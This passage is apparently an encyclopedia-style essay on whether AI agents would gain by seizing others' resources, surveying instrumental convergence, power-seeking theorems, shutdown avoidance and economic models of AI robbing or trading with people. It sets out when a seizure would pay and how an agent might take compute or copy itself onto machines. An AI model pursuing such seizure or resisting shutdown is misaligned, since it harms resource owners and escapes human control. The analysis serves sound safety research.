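# Whether AI Agents Gain by Taking Over the Resources and Territory of Others

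## What expansion means and why an AI agent might want it

An AI agent is a computer system, sometimes with a robot body, that chooses its actions according to how well they serve its goals. Many AI risk researchers expect capable agents to gather resources whatever their goals, because money, computers, energy and raw materials help with almost anything. People, companies and other agents already hold much of these resources. Whether an agent would gain by taking them is a question for decision theory, which studies how choices serve the chooser's goals, and for game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others do.

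The definition of an agent is loose. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds that an agent has beliefs about the world and behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve its goals. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, fits that description better once a developer builds it into a larger program in which a user states an objective, the model draws up a plan, and the program carries out the plan and feeds back the results. An ordinary chess program fits it badly. It looks for winning moves, but it considers only moves on the board and cannot represent a bank account or a power switch, let alone act on one. A chess-playing machine is nevertheless one of the standard examples in the literature, and a critical blog post, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), treats the argument built on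 it as a claim about the kind of AI that already exists. The argument applies only to a system that has options beyond the board.

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is what it wants only because it helps with a final goal. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, which Tarsney traces to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. It needs steel and electricity to make them, so getting those becomes an instrumental goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, describe how a clever enough system might fool people, amass resources and turn as much matter as possible into paperclips. An agent that wanted to cure cancer or compute the digits of pi would find mostly the same things useful. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that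 agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources.

### The original arguments

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) was the first to argue, in *The Basic AI Drives*, that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources. He described this as one of several "drives", or tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk*, given at a 2008 conference, Omohundro (2009) argued that this is because space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) make almost any goal easier to reach. His example was a robot built to play chess, which would try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources.

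The later paper *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains why a chess robot might commit burglary. The robot has a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and this one rewards winning games against good players. The robot needs computing power to choose its moves, and it could use money for chess books and tutors. It could get both by breaking into computers and robbing banks. Because the utility function doesn't penalize burglary, the robot's goals give it a reason to commit burglary and no reason to refrain, even if it dislikes no one.

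Omohundro's 2008 talk says little about the people who already hold the resources, except that the system has no built-in concern about whom it hurts. The 2013 version lists ways a system might take what others have: trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder. Omohundro does not work out when a rational system would prefer one of these to another. But he observes that laws and their enforcement usually keep human sociopaths from causing harm, and he recommends a similar legal structure for machines, along with cooperative goals. If enforcement can hold back an agent with no scruples, then what that agent does depends on what it would lose by stealing as well as on its drive toward resources.

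*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named the convergence thesis and gave it most of its present form. Its argument for resource acquisition concerns a superintelligence, a system that reasons about means and ends far better than any human. With mature technology, such a system could use matter and energy for almost any goal by turning them into computers, backup copies or defences. Acquiring more of them would also take far less effort. Once the system can build self-replicating spacecraft, launching one successful probe would give it access to a large portion of the observable universe, provided no one lives there. Even slightly useful resources would then be worth acquiring. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build computers that plan the planet's affairs better, or to protect it.

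Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use further resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is less useful than the one before, but the agent continues as long as it gives up nothing that matters to it and has nothing better to do. Such a tiny benefit justifies expansion only if the agent loses almost nothing by expanding, which is rarely the case when a wary owner holds the resources.

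Bostrom's argument for unlimited acquisition assumes what he calls a singleton, an agent with no significant rivals. Agents that compete with others of similar power may gain less from expansion than they invest in it, and a late starter may find that others have already secured everything within reach. He adds that uncertainty about rivals complicates the picture "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". He is less reassuring about cases where humans hold the resources and the agent is far stronger. A machine that computes digits of pi may cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields more digits, and turn on them when it expects their destruction to yield more. He leaves open how often attack would be the better option for the machine.

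### Unclaimed, bought and taken

Expansion means bringing more resources under an agent's control. An agent can expand in three ways. It can take unclaimed resources, such as the matter of an asteroid that nobody has reached. It can gain resources by purchase or agreement, for example by renting servers, buying a factory or earning a bigger budget from its owner. Or it can seize territory, taking it without the holder's consent. Territory here means anything that an agent or person already controls, such as machines, accounts or physical space. Manipulation is harder to classify, and Omohundro places it between trade and theft. It counts as seizure if the holder would have refused had they known the facts, because they did not really consent.

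The literature does not always distinguish gaining resources from taking them from others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that rational agents will tend to "seize" all available resources, but they use the word for any action an agent takes to enlarge its own pool. An agent that puts up solar panels on empty ground has seized resources in this sense without taking anything from anyone. Readers who assume the ordinary meaning will mistake the conclusion for a much more alarming one. Elsewhere, Benson-Tilsen and Soares do address seizure in the ordinary sense, and their model predicts that agents will trade and cooperate only while this gains them more than taking the same resources by force or other means.

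Bostrom's strongest case is expansion into unclaimed space, but an agent that could expand there might still take what others own. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute a contrary view to the physicist Frank Tipler, who held that resources are too abundant for powerful agents to bother with humanity's. Abundance would protect humanity's resources only if unclaimed ones were as easy to reach. An agent running in a data centre today has no access to asteroids, and every computer within its reach has an owner.

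For software, territory is mostly compute (processor time, memory and storage), accounts with their permissions, and space on shared servers. Almost all of it belongs to someone, including idle processors. An agent can copy itself onto a machine or log in with a stolen password, and the owner may keep working as before without noticing. On a crowded server, however, processor time that one program uses is unavailable to the rest, so an agent can take territory by starting more jobs than its share allows or by shutting down someone else's. An agent can also lose these gains quickly, because an owner who notices can change the password or cut the power.

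Physical systems hold more familiar kinds of territory, such as land, buildings, machinery, materials and a supply of energy. Two robots cannot both fill the same warehouse. If one takes it from the other, the loser usually notices, and the taker has to defend what it took. Software also depends on physical territory, since every server sits in a building that someone owns and uses electricity that someone supplies. An agent that secretly took over a thousand machines would still depend on the people who keep them running, unless it took over that work as well.

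### From incentive to action

The arguments above concern what an agent would have reason to do, which may differ from what it does. Bostrom objects to the word "drive" partly because it suggests an urge. He points out that filing a tax return is a convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, yet no one would say that humans have a drive to file tax returns. He also holds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons that apply to it, which implies that a less intelligent one may overlook them.

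*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's thesis, divides it into a weak claim that a generic AI design could end up with these drives and a strong claim that it very likely would. The assessment finds strong evidence in Omohundro's paper for the weak claim. That seems right, because an argument from the usefulness of resources can show that a tendency would make sense for many possible agents, but not which agents developers will build or what training will do to them. Even the usefulness is disputed. Tarsney reports that the philosophers Gallow and Thorstad have questioned whether theorists have shown power to be a convergent goal at all. The next section covers the formal results on power.

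*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes most clearly between a theoretical model and an actual machine. In the model, an incentive means that one course of action scores higher than another, given certain objectives, options and consequences. Training a system with rewards does not ensure that the finished system pursues reward or notices every opportunity in the model. Showing that a particular AI will expand requires evidence about that AI, including its abilities, its opportunities and the safeguards around it.

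If an agent gains resources that add new options at no cost, and its old options remain available and keep their value, the best result it can attain is at least as good as before, though not necessarily better. Real acquisition rarely meets these conditions, because it takes time, changes the surroundings and provokes responses. Seizure most clearly fails to meet them, since the holder has strong reason to respond.

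### When seizure pays

To keep track of those costs it helps to write them down in one place. The inequality below is a bookkeeping device and not a published result. Seizure pays when

p × k × G > C + (1 − p) × L + T

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, G is the value of what the agent would take, and k is the share of G that would serve the agent's current goals. That share falls below 1 if whatever ends up controlling the resources, perhaps a copy or a more capable successor, pursues something else. C is the value the agent uses up in trying, whether or not it succeeds. L is the further loss if it fails, such as being shut down or losing what it already had. T is what the agent would have gained by dealing peacefully instead. All the quantities except p and k are in units of value to the agent, according to its own final goals. A thousand servers may be worth a great deal to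 a machine that computes pi, but almost nothing to one whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips and which has already made them.

An agent that attacks has a chance p of ending up with kG − C and a chance 1 − p of ending up with −L − C, while an agent that deals peacefully gets T. Setting the expected value of attack above T and collecting terms gives the inequality above. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, proposed a comparison of this form, in which how likely an AI is to attack depends on how the expected utility of cooperation compares with that of successful and failed aggression. Shulman concluded that AIs that might defeat humanity but could not count on it pose less danger, because they are less likely to win and so have less reason to attack. One of Shulman's remedies was to build systems whose demands are easy to satisfy. Such a system gets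 nearly everything it wants from T, and taking more adds little to G.

Suppose p = 0.6, G = 100, C = 10, L = 50 and T = 20. The right-hand side is then 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 20 = 50. If everything the agent takes will serve its present goals, k is 1 and the left-hand side is 60, so seizure is worthwhile. If a fifth of the worth will go to other ends, k is 0.8 and the left-hand side drops to 48, so seizure is no longer worthwhile, even though the odds of winning and the size of the prize are the same. The break-even value of k is about 0.83. The result is also sensitive to the other terms. With k still at 0.8, lowering L from 50 to 40 reduces the right-hand side to 46, which makes seizure worthwhile again.

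The numbers are invented, and the formula is simpler than any real case. It treats success as all or nothing, although an agent might capture half of its target. It treats p and C as independent, although an agent that commits more resources to an attack usually has better odds. It also applies k only to the spoils, which assumes that an agent that stays at peace keeps its present goals.

Loose versions of the argument tend to set T at zero, which assumes that the holders of resources have nothing to offer. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) disputes this even for an AI of overwhelming ability whose goals conflict with ours. It argues that those two features are not enough to produce unrestrained theft, and that trade will occur as long as the AI is somewhat patient. The following sections each test one or more of the terms, starting with G and whether additional resources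 are worth something to almost any agent.

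## Whether more power serves almost any goal

New options that cost nothing and leave the old ones intact never lower the best result an agent can attain, since it can ignore them. Write EU(x) for the expected utility of option x, which is the average worth of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. If a new resource enlarges the agent's options from a set A to a set B that contains A, then

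max EU(x) for x in B ≥ max EU(x) for x in A

Tarsney points out that the same reasoning applies to information. Good proved in 1966 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, because the agent can always ignore it.

The result is secure, but it establishes little. In the inequality at the end of the last section, it bears only on G, the value of what the agent would take, and not on C, L or T. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow describes some of the costs it leaves out. More options take longer to think through, and having them can breed resentment and competition among those with fewer. And if an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources on the way to the shop would be irrational because it would delay the delivery. If power is defined as the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, it is certainly useful, but Gallow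 remarks that cost-free birthday candles are useful in the same sense.

### Theorems about keeping options open

Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already built a formal model of agents that gather resources when Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to prove which choices are best for most of the goals an agent might have. They used the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward). In this model an agent moves among a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much it cares about later rewards. They defined the power of a state s as

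POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the largest total discounted reward an agent starting from s can collect, R(s) is the reward for starting at s, and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In a small example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent's power after shutdown is 1/2, because only one state is available. In the right-hand room it can settle in whichever of two states it prefers, so its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two random numbers. Turner and colleagues proved that going right is optimal for "most" reward functions, meaning that if any function's rewards are shuffled among the states in every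 possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the right-hand room as favour shutdown.

Their theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and involve no second agent from whom to take anything. They conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment" (quoted in Thorstad 2026, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*), but they did not prove this, and it is the part of their work that matters for seizure.

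### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

Tarsney wanted a result that did not depend on discounted rewards or on a particular kind of environment. In Tarsney's version, the agent faces a decision tree in which some forks are choices and others are chance events with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy tells the agent what to do at each choice, and following it gives the agent a lottery, which is a probability for each outcome. An agent's position in the tree therefore amounts to a set of lotteries it can choose from, and Tarsney assumes that it picks the one with the highest expected utility.

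Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random to represent ignorance about what the agent wants. The draw favours no outcome over any other, and every pattern of preferences has some chance of coming up except indifference between all outcomes, which has probability zero. The agent then chooses between two paths, one of which gives it more of some advantage. The advantage is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to take that path as the other, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to take it, and absolutely convergent if the agent takes it with probability 1.

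Power, on this account, is a larger set of lotteries to pick from, but a set can be larger in several ways. The simplest is inclusion, where the larger set contains everything in the smaller one and more. Suppose one path lets the agent have outcome X or Y, and another lets it have X, Y or Z. Leaving ties aside, an agent with random preferences likes Z best a third of the time, and then it takes the second path. The rest of the time both paths are equally good and it picks at random. It therefore takes the more powerful path with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, which makes power in this sense strictly convergent but not absolutely convergent.

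Absolute convergence requires the new set to extend beyond the old one in every direction. Suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a probability of 0.6, leaving 0.2 for each of the others. More computing power would let it raise the 0.6 to 0.8 and lower the others to 0.1 each. The agent is better off with the extra power whatever it wants, unless it is indifferent between all the outcomes. It will also accept some risk to get that power. If its utilities for the three outcomes are 1, 0.5 and 0, its expected utility is 0.7 without the extra power and 0.85 with it. If a failed attempt to get the power leaves the agent with its worst outcome, the attempt is worth making when the chance of failure is below about 18%.

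Tarsney argues that survival usually passes this test, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. The case for money, energy and computing power is weaker. The claim that they help with every goal an agent could have depends on a good deal of idealisation, and most real choices open some possibilities while closing others, so neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's.

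One can loosen the comparison by considering only the size and shape of an agent's set, regardless of which outcomes the agent can reach. By that standard, an agent that can choose between two outcomes has more power than one that faces a coin toss between two different outcomes. But the first agent would still prefer the coin toss if it liked both of the toss's outcomes better than its own. Tarsney shows that the loosened version of inclusion is only weakly convergent. The loosened version of the stricter test is strictly convergent, so a random agent is more likely than not to favour power in that sense, but is not certain to in any given case.

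### Easy and hard to please

Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no complete ranking of situations by power is convergent, even in the weak sense. The proof uses two agents with opposite temperaments and two paths to the same ten possible outcomes. The first path lets an agent eliminate one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12 and leaves each of the others at 1/12.

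An agent that is easy to please assigns a value of 1 to nine of the ten outcomes and 0 to the tenth. On the first path it eliminates the bad outcome and expects 1. On the second it expects 11/12, because the bad outcome keeps its 1/12 chance. An agent that is hard to please assigns 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest, so it expects 1/9 on the first path and 3/12 on the second. The easy-to-please agent therefore takes the first path and the hard-to-please agent takes the second, so no ranking of the two paths by power predicts both choices. Which path most agents take depends on which kind of agent is more common, so predicting a random agent's choice requires some knowledge of how agents come by their goals.

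The same difficulty affects predictions about territory. An easily pleased agent mainly wants protection against a few disasters, so it might value a secure backup more than a thousand extra servers, particularly if taking the servers would make enemies. A hard-to-please agent that needs one improbable result might want every server it can get. Both agents seek power, so knowing that an agent seeks power is not enough to predict whether it will seize anything.

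The difficulty shrinks as an agent comes within reach of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximizes expected utility, however easy or hard it is to please, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that convergence is a better guide to the behaviour of agents with a good chance of such power, though even they may decline it if their prospects are already very good or if the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. It is a poorer guide in a world of many comparable agents, where none can hope for anything close to absolute power and where pursuing power is dangerous and rules out other good things, such as a quiet private life. In the inequality, the presence of many capable rivals lowers p and G and raises C and L.

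### Having power and pursuing it

In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom moves in passing from the claim that something would help an agent to the claim that the agent will probably pursue it. Gallow and Thorstad both object to this step. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because Gallow values the time it would take more than the wealth, even before counting the chance of failure. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare matter too.

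The inequality can accommodate both examples. The billionaire case is about C and p. Thorstad's scruples also belong under C, because every term measures value by the agent's own final goals, and an agent that cares about its victims loses something whenever it robs them. An agent that doesn't care about them has no such loss. One could therefore reply to Thorstad that the convergence argument was always about agents whose goals leave other people out, and that Thorstad's reluctance to rob banks is no guide to how those agents would act. Whether AI systems will have such goals is a separate question, and Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting them are weak. Part of the evidence is a conversation with GPT-4o, which Thorstad describes as far from the best model. Thorstad asked it to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. Asked whether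 it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a language model can recognise the objection, but weaker evidence about what an agent with access to real machines would do.

Thorstad also objects to proofs that count reward functions, such as the one by Turner and colleagues. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it only counts sheep. Dreamland has more states than either room, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going in. Developers could then make a dangerous agent harmless by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to the agent's choice, both here and in the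 shutdown case. A related objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Thorstad would help an old lady across the street. Swapping the values of helping and robbing her would produce a robber, but that does not mean Thorstad avoids being one only by luck.

These objections weaken arguments from counting, including the loosened comparisons in Tarsney's paper. They do not apply when the new set of lotteries extends beyond the old one in every direction, because every agent that cares about anything then prefers more power, whatever its actual goals. This version of the argument does not require shuffling utilities or counting states, but real choices rarely meet its condition. Tarsney also concedes giving no reason to think that developers will produce agents with anything like random goals.

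Thorstad mainly argues against the claim of catastrophic pursuit, which holds that a wide range of agents would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Much of the criticism concerns whether agents would seek that much power. An agent could gain from taking over a rival's servers without wanting to disempower humanity, so one can accept most of Thorstad's case and still expect a good deal of smaller-scale seizure. Tarsney responds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. Tarsney thinks it would be more useful to know the probability that such an agent seeks power when its chance of success is small and failure would have serious consequences for it. Nobody can calculate that probability without a defensible account of where the agent's goals come from.

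Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random and works out which choices they would favour. For any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other. Even so, Gallow finds that some kinds of choice are more likely than others. A random agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources, though these may overlap with the other three in particular decisions.

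The bias against chance arises because a gamble's expected utility averages over outcomes that the agent likes and outcomes that it dislikes. The average tends to fall near the middle, and middling options are seldom the best. Suppose an agent has three options, one with a certain outcome and two that are coin tosses, each between two other outcomes, and that its utilities for the five outcomes are independent draws from the same bell curve. The certain option is best about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias. This modest effect counts against seizure, which is usually a gamble. The bias towards later choices favours seizure if success would open up more of them, because an opening move that leads to many choices is part of many possible plans. In an online reply to a reader, Gallow admitted to having no idea which bias would be stronger in the case that the reader had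 described.

A weakness of Gallow's method is its assumption that how much an agent likes one possible world is independent of how much it likes any other. Most goals that anyone would build into a machine have more structure than that. A paperclip maximizer that likes a world with a million paperclips will like a world with a million and one slightly better, and this regularity makes steel useful to it in many situations. Assuming independence removes the regularity, and with it much of the reason to expect resources to be useful. Tarsney's conditions do not require independence. Gallow has answered critics of the assumption by asking them to say what the right distribution over desires would be. The request is reasonable, but Proposition 5 shows why it is hard to meet, since in many choices the prediction depends on exactly that distribution.

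### When one agent's power is another's loss

Nothing so far implies that an agent gains power by taking it from someone else. Power is rivalrous when one agent can have more of it only if another has less. Tarsney gives an example where it is not rivalrous at all. A group of friends ordering a pizza all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would go along. Each friend could bring about any possible order, so by Tarsney's definition each has absolute power over the pizza. Once people want different toppings and refuse to defer, one person can be sure of getting an order only if the others can't block it. An agent that seeks power under those conditions must to some extent seek to disempower others. Tarsney leaves open exactly when those conditions hold.

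Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, placed two simulated agents, one representing a human and one a powerful AI, in a maze of 31 cells. The human agent first learned the best moves for each of many randomly generated reward functions. The researchers then froze what it had learned and let the AI learn its own best moves against it, because they assumed a powerful AI would learn so fast that humans would seem to be standing still. They adapted Turner and colleagues' measure of power to two agents, defining an agent's power at a given pair of positions as the future reward it could expect from there, averaged over many pairs of reward functions. In the maze experiments, the two agents' rewards were statistically independent, so neither agent had a goal of helping or harming the other.

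They then calculated the correlation between the two agents' power across every pair of positions. A correlation of −1 would mean that positions giving one agent more power gave the other correspondingly less, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. They ran the maze with short-sighted agents, for which each step of delay cut a reward's value by 90%, and with far-sighted agents, for which it cut the value by 1%. They ran it both with and without a rule that forbade the agents to occupy the same cell.

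| | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, even though their goals were unrelated. Harris and simonsdsuo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default." In one comparison, the human agent's power was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI stood at a junction, where it had more moves available. When the two agents had identical goals, their power rose and fell together. On a smaller grid, the conflict disappeared once the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2.

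The correlations in the left-hand column are less impressive than they look, because the researchers attached rewards to pairs of positions rather than to single cells. Whenever the AI moved, the human agent faced a different set of rewards. If each agent's rewards had depended only on its own cell, two agents that could pass through each other would not have affected each other, and the correlations would have been zero. Some real goals do depend on where others are and what they are doing, but the conflict in those two experiments came from how the researchers assigned the rewards, not from competition for space.

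The right-hand column does involve such competition. The rule against sharing a cell eased the conflict between short-sighted agents a little, because standing next to each other restricted them both and gave them a common interest in keeping apart. The rule made the conflict between far-sighted agents worse. The maze had a dead-end corridor, and the AI's power was highest when the human agent was inside it and the AI was close enough to block the way out. The human agent's power was much lower in those positions. The AI's advantage from blocking appeared quite abruptly as γ rose past about 0.9, so a less patient AI would have gained little from it.

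Harris and simonsdsuo describe their findings as existence proofs from anecdotal examples, and the corridor is a good example. It shows that an agent with no interest in harming another can still gain by restricting it when the two need the same space, but not how often this would happen outside the maze. There, the blocked agent might learn to stay out of the corridor, fight back or offer something for safe passage. The human agent in the maze could do none of these things, so the AI risked no retaliation and gave up no trade by blocking it. This amounts to setting both L and T to zero.

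## When taking resources beats trading for them

An agent that needs what someone else owns can often buy it, and its gain from doing so is T in the inequality. Hall and Waser had expected trade to be the better choice, arguing that powerful AI systems would behave ethically because cooperation and exchange are useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built their model partly to test that argument.

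### A universe divided into regions

In the model, the universe consists of n regions, and region i is in some state sᵢ. At each step the agent picks an action for every region. It also has a pool of resources to divide among the regions, and what it puts into a region determines what it can do there. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Technology counts as a resource too, so a furnace that turns ore into steel belongs in the pool along with the ore. The agent's utility is the sum of a separate utility for each region:

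U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Only the final state counts, and the agent follows whichever feasible strategy makes U highest.

The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there. If people live in such a region, the agent has no wish to hurt them, but it also places no value on what they have built, so it will act there only to get resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources the agent puts in and produces new ones. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later generate more than that.

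Now let u be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region i. Suppose there is a plan b for those other regions that needs extra resources, and a cheap lunch in region i that would supply them in time without getting in b's way. The main theorem is that, for an agent indifferent to region i,

if U(b) > u, then every optimal strategy extracts new resources from region i.

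The theorem holds because a strategy that extracts nothing from region i gets at most u elsewhere, while the cheap lunch combined with b gets U(b), and region i itself contributes the same amount in both cases. A further theorem covers an agent that cares slightly about region i. If Δu is the most that the region's state can change the agent's utility, the condition becomes U(b) > u + Δu. An agent that could make 1,000 paperclips without the region's steel and 1,050 with it would take the steel if the region's state mattered to it by at most 30 paperclips. If it mattered by 60, the theorem would not settle whether the agent takes the steel.

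An agent can satisfy the theorem without force, for example by buying steel from the people in region i. The prediction that agents trade only while trade yields more than force comes from the assumption that the agent always chooses the best strategy. If trade would bring in 40 units of steel after expenses and force would bring in 100, an agent with a use for all 100 will use force. If resistance cut the yield from force to 30, it would trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that Waser's view is reasonable as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

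"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" uses a toy model, the Bit Universe, to show how thoroughly an agent would take over others' resources. Each region is a row of m cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X, and it can spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives more weight to some regions than to others. If it gives a region no weight, and the other regions start with at least m zeros between them, it leaves at most one cell in that region unburned. If it gives the region some weight, it turns cells into 1s or burns them until at most one 0 remains. In both cases, residents who wanted some particular pattern of 0s and 1s lose it.

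Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the same reasoning to answer Tipler's argument from abundance. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds another 10⁸ joules in plants and other living matter, about ten days' worth of sunlight. An agent that can collect energy from both the Earth and the asteroid belt will do so, even if the asteroid belt is easier, unless stripping the Earth takes more resources than it yields. In the model the agent can always do both, because it acts in every region at every step and never runs short of time or attention.

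Some less obvious assumptions in the model also favour taking. The theorems do not cover a war that destroys part of the agent's resources, because such a war would not be a "cheap lunch". Regions affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources, so people whose region the agent strips cannot attack its factories elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model also simplifies by assuming that the agent always finds the best strategy, stands outside the universe it acts on, and treats other agents only as features of a region whose behaviour it can predict.

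### The jungle economy

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy without property rights, in which agents are ranked by strength and any agent can take whatever it likes from a weaker one. A jungle equilibrium is a division of goods in which no agent both wants to take more and is able to. Letting the agents choose in order of strength, starting with the strongest, produces such a division. If there are as many houses as agents and each agent can use only one, the strongest gets its favourite and the weakest gets whichever house is left.

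Under standard assumptions, this outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other division would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. It may still be brutal for the weak, who get something only because Piccione and Rubinstein limit how much each agent can consume. Without that limit, they point out, the strongest agent takes everything. Whether an AI has a limit depends on its goal, and a paperclip maximizer has no such limit.

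Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, added an AI to this jungle. Humans have strengths s from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and a person of strength s holds f(s) units of resources. The AI starts with nothing and gets utility π(x) from x units. Gans assumes that it can take from all weaker people at once, as in the extension of the jungle model by Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017), in *Pareto efficiency in the jungle*. If X is the total of all resources, Proposition 1 states that the AI ends up with all of them when two conditions hold:

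- its strength is greater than 1, so it can overpower any human;
- π′(X) > 0, so it would still have a use for more even when it already held everything.

A paperclip maker with today's technology doesn't meet the second condition, because it needs metal and machinery and has no use for most other things. Gans therefore assumes the AI can invest in ways to make paperclips from more materials.

A new AI would not start out stronger than everyone, so Gans also lets it buy strength. Reaching strength y costs c(y) and gives the AI the resources of everyone weaker than y. It chooses y to maximise

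∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

Proposition 2 gives two conditions, either of which is enough for the AI to choose y = 1 and take everything:

- f′(s) ≤ c″(s) for all s, and f(1) > c′(1);
- f(s) > c′(s) for all s.

The second condition is that robbing the next strongest person always brings in more resources than the AI uses to gain the extra strength. The first condition is a special case of the second, because if the net gain from each further person never rises as the AI works its way up, and is still positive for the strongest person, it must be positive for everyone. Gans adds that the AI must be able to draw the resources for each increase in strength from what it has already taken.

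Suppose people hold equal amounts, so that f(s) = 100 for everyone and the total is 100. If c(y) = 40y², the marginal cost of strength is 80y, which never reaches 100, so the AI takes everything and keeps 100 − 40 = 60. If strength costs twice as much, c(y) = 80y² and the marginal cost is 160y, which reaches 100 at y = 0.625. The AI stops there with 62.5 − 31.25 = 31.25, and the strongest 37.5% of people keep what they have. Robbing everyone would still be profitable, but the AI would keep only 100 − 80 = 20.

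The distribution of wealth matters as well as the total. If the strong own more, with f(s) = 200s, the total is still 100 units, but the AI's profit with the expensive technology becomes 100y² − 80y² = 20y². This profit is highest at y = 1, where the AI takes everything and gains 20. The AI can therefore be worse off than in the equal society and still have reason to rob everyone, because the strongest people own the most.

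Gans's optimisation problem leaves out trade, but one can add it. Suppose the AI in the equal society could earn 20 by trading with everyone, and proportionately less if it traded only with those it had not robbed. With the expensive technology, its total is 100y − 80y² + 20(1 − y), which is highest at y = 0.5. It robs the weaker half, trades with the stronger half and ends up with 40. With the cheap technology it still robs everybody, so trade on these terms protects only people who would already be costly to rob.

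All of this assumes that using strength costs nothing, since c(y) covers only the cost of becoming strong, not the cost of overcoming resistance. It also rules out coalitions, so robbing a thousand people together is no harder than robbing them one at a time. Piccione and Rubinstein defend costless force on the ground that textbook models of markets also ignore the costs of trading and of enforcing property rights. That makes the comparison between the two simple models fair, but it is a poor reason to expect that a real machine could use force without cost. Gans concludes that an AI might choose not to build up power at all, because it would need help from a specialised AI that it could not control.

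Force and trade can also work together. *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Houba and Luttens, 2025) studies two agents in a world where property rights protect some divisions of goods from coercion but not others. After the stronger agent has taken what it can, both can usually still gain by trading, so they rarely end up with the division that taking alone would produce. Force then matters mainly as a threat that gets the stronger agent better terms. A powerful AI that trades with people may therefore give them much less in return than it would if it could not rob them.

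### What comparative advantage can promise

The best-known reason to expect unequal parties to trade is comparative advantage, a principle associated with David Ricardo. Even if one party is better at making everything, both can gain by trading when each makes more of what it gives up least to produce.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers. This saves the person 10,000 joules and the AI 10, because the AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers instead of 20 to make a video. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy the person spent on one, so it would much rather have that energy than trade for the video.

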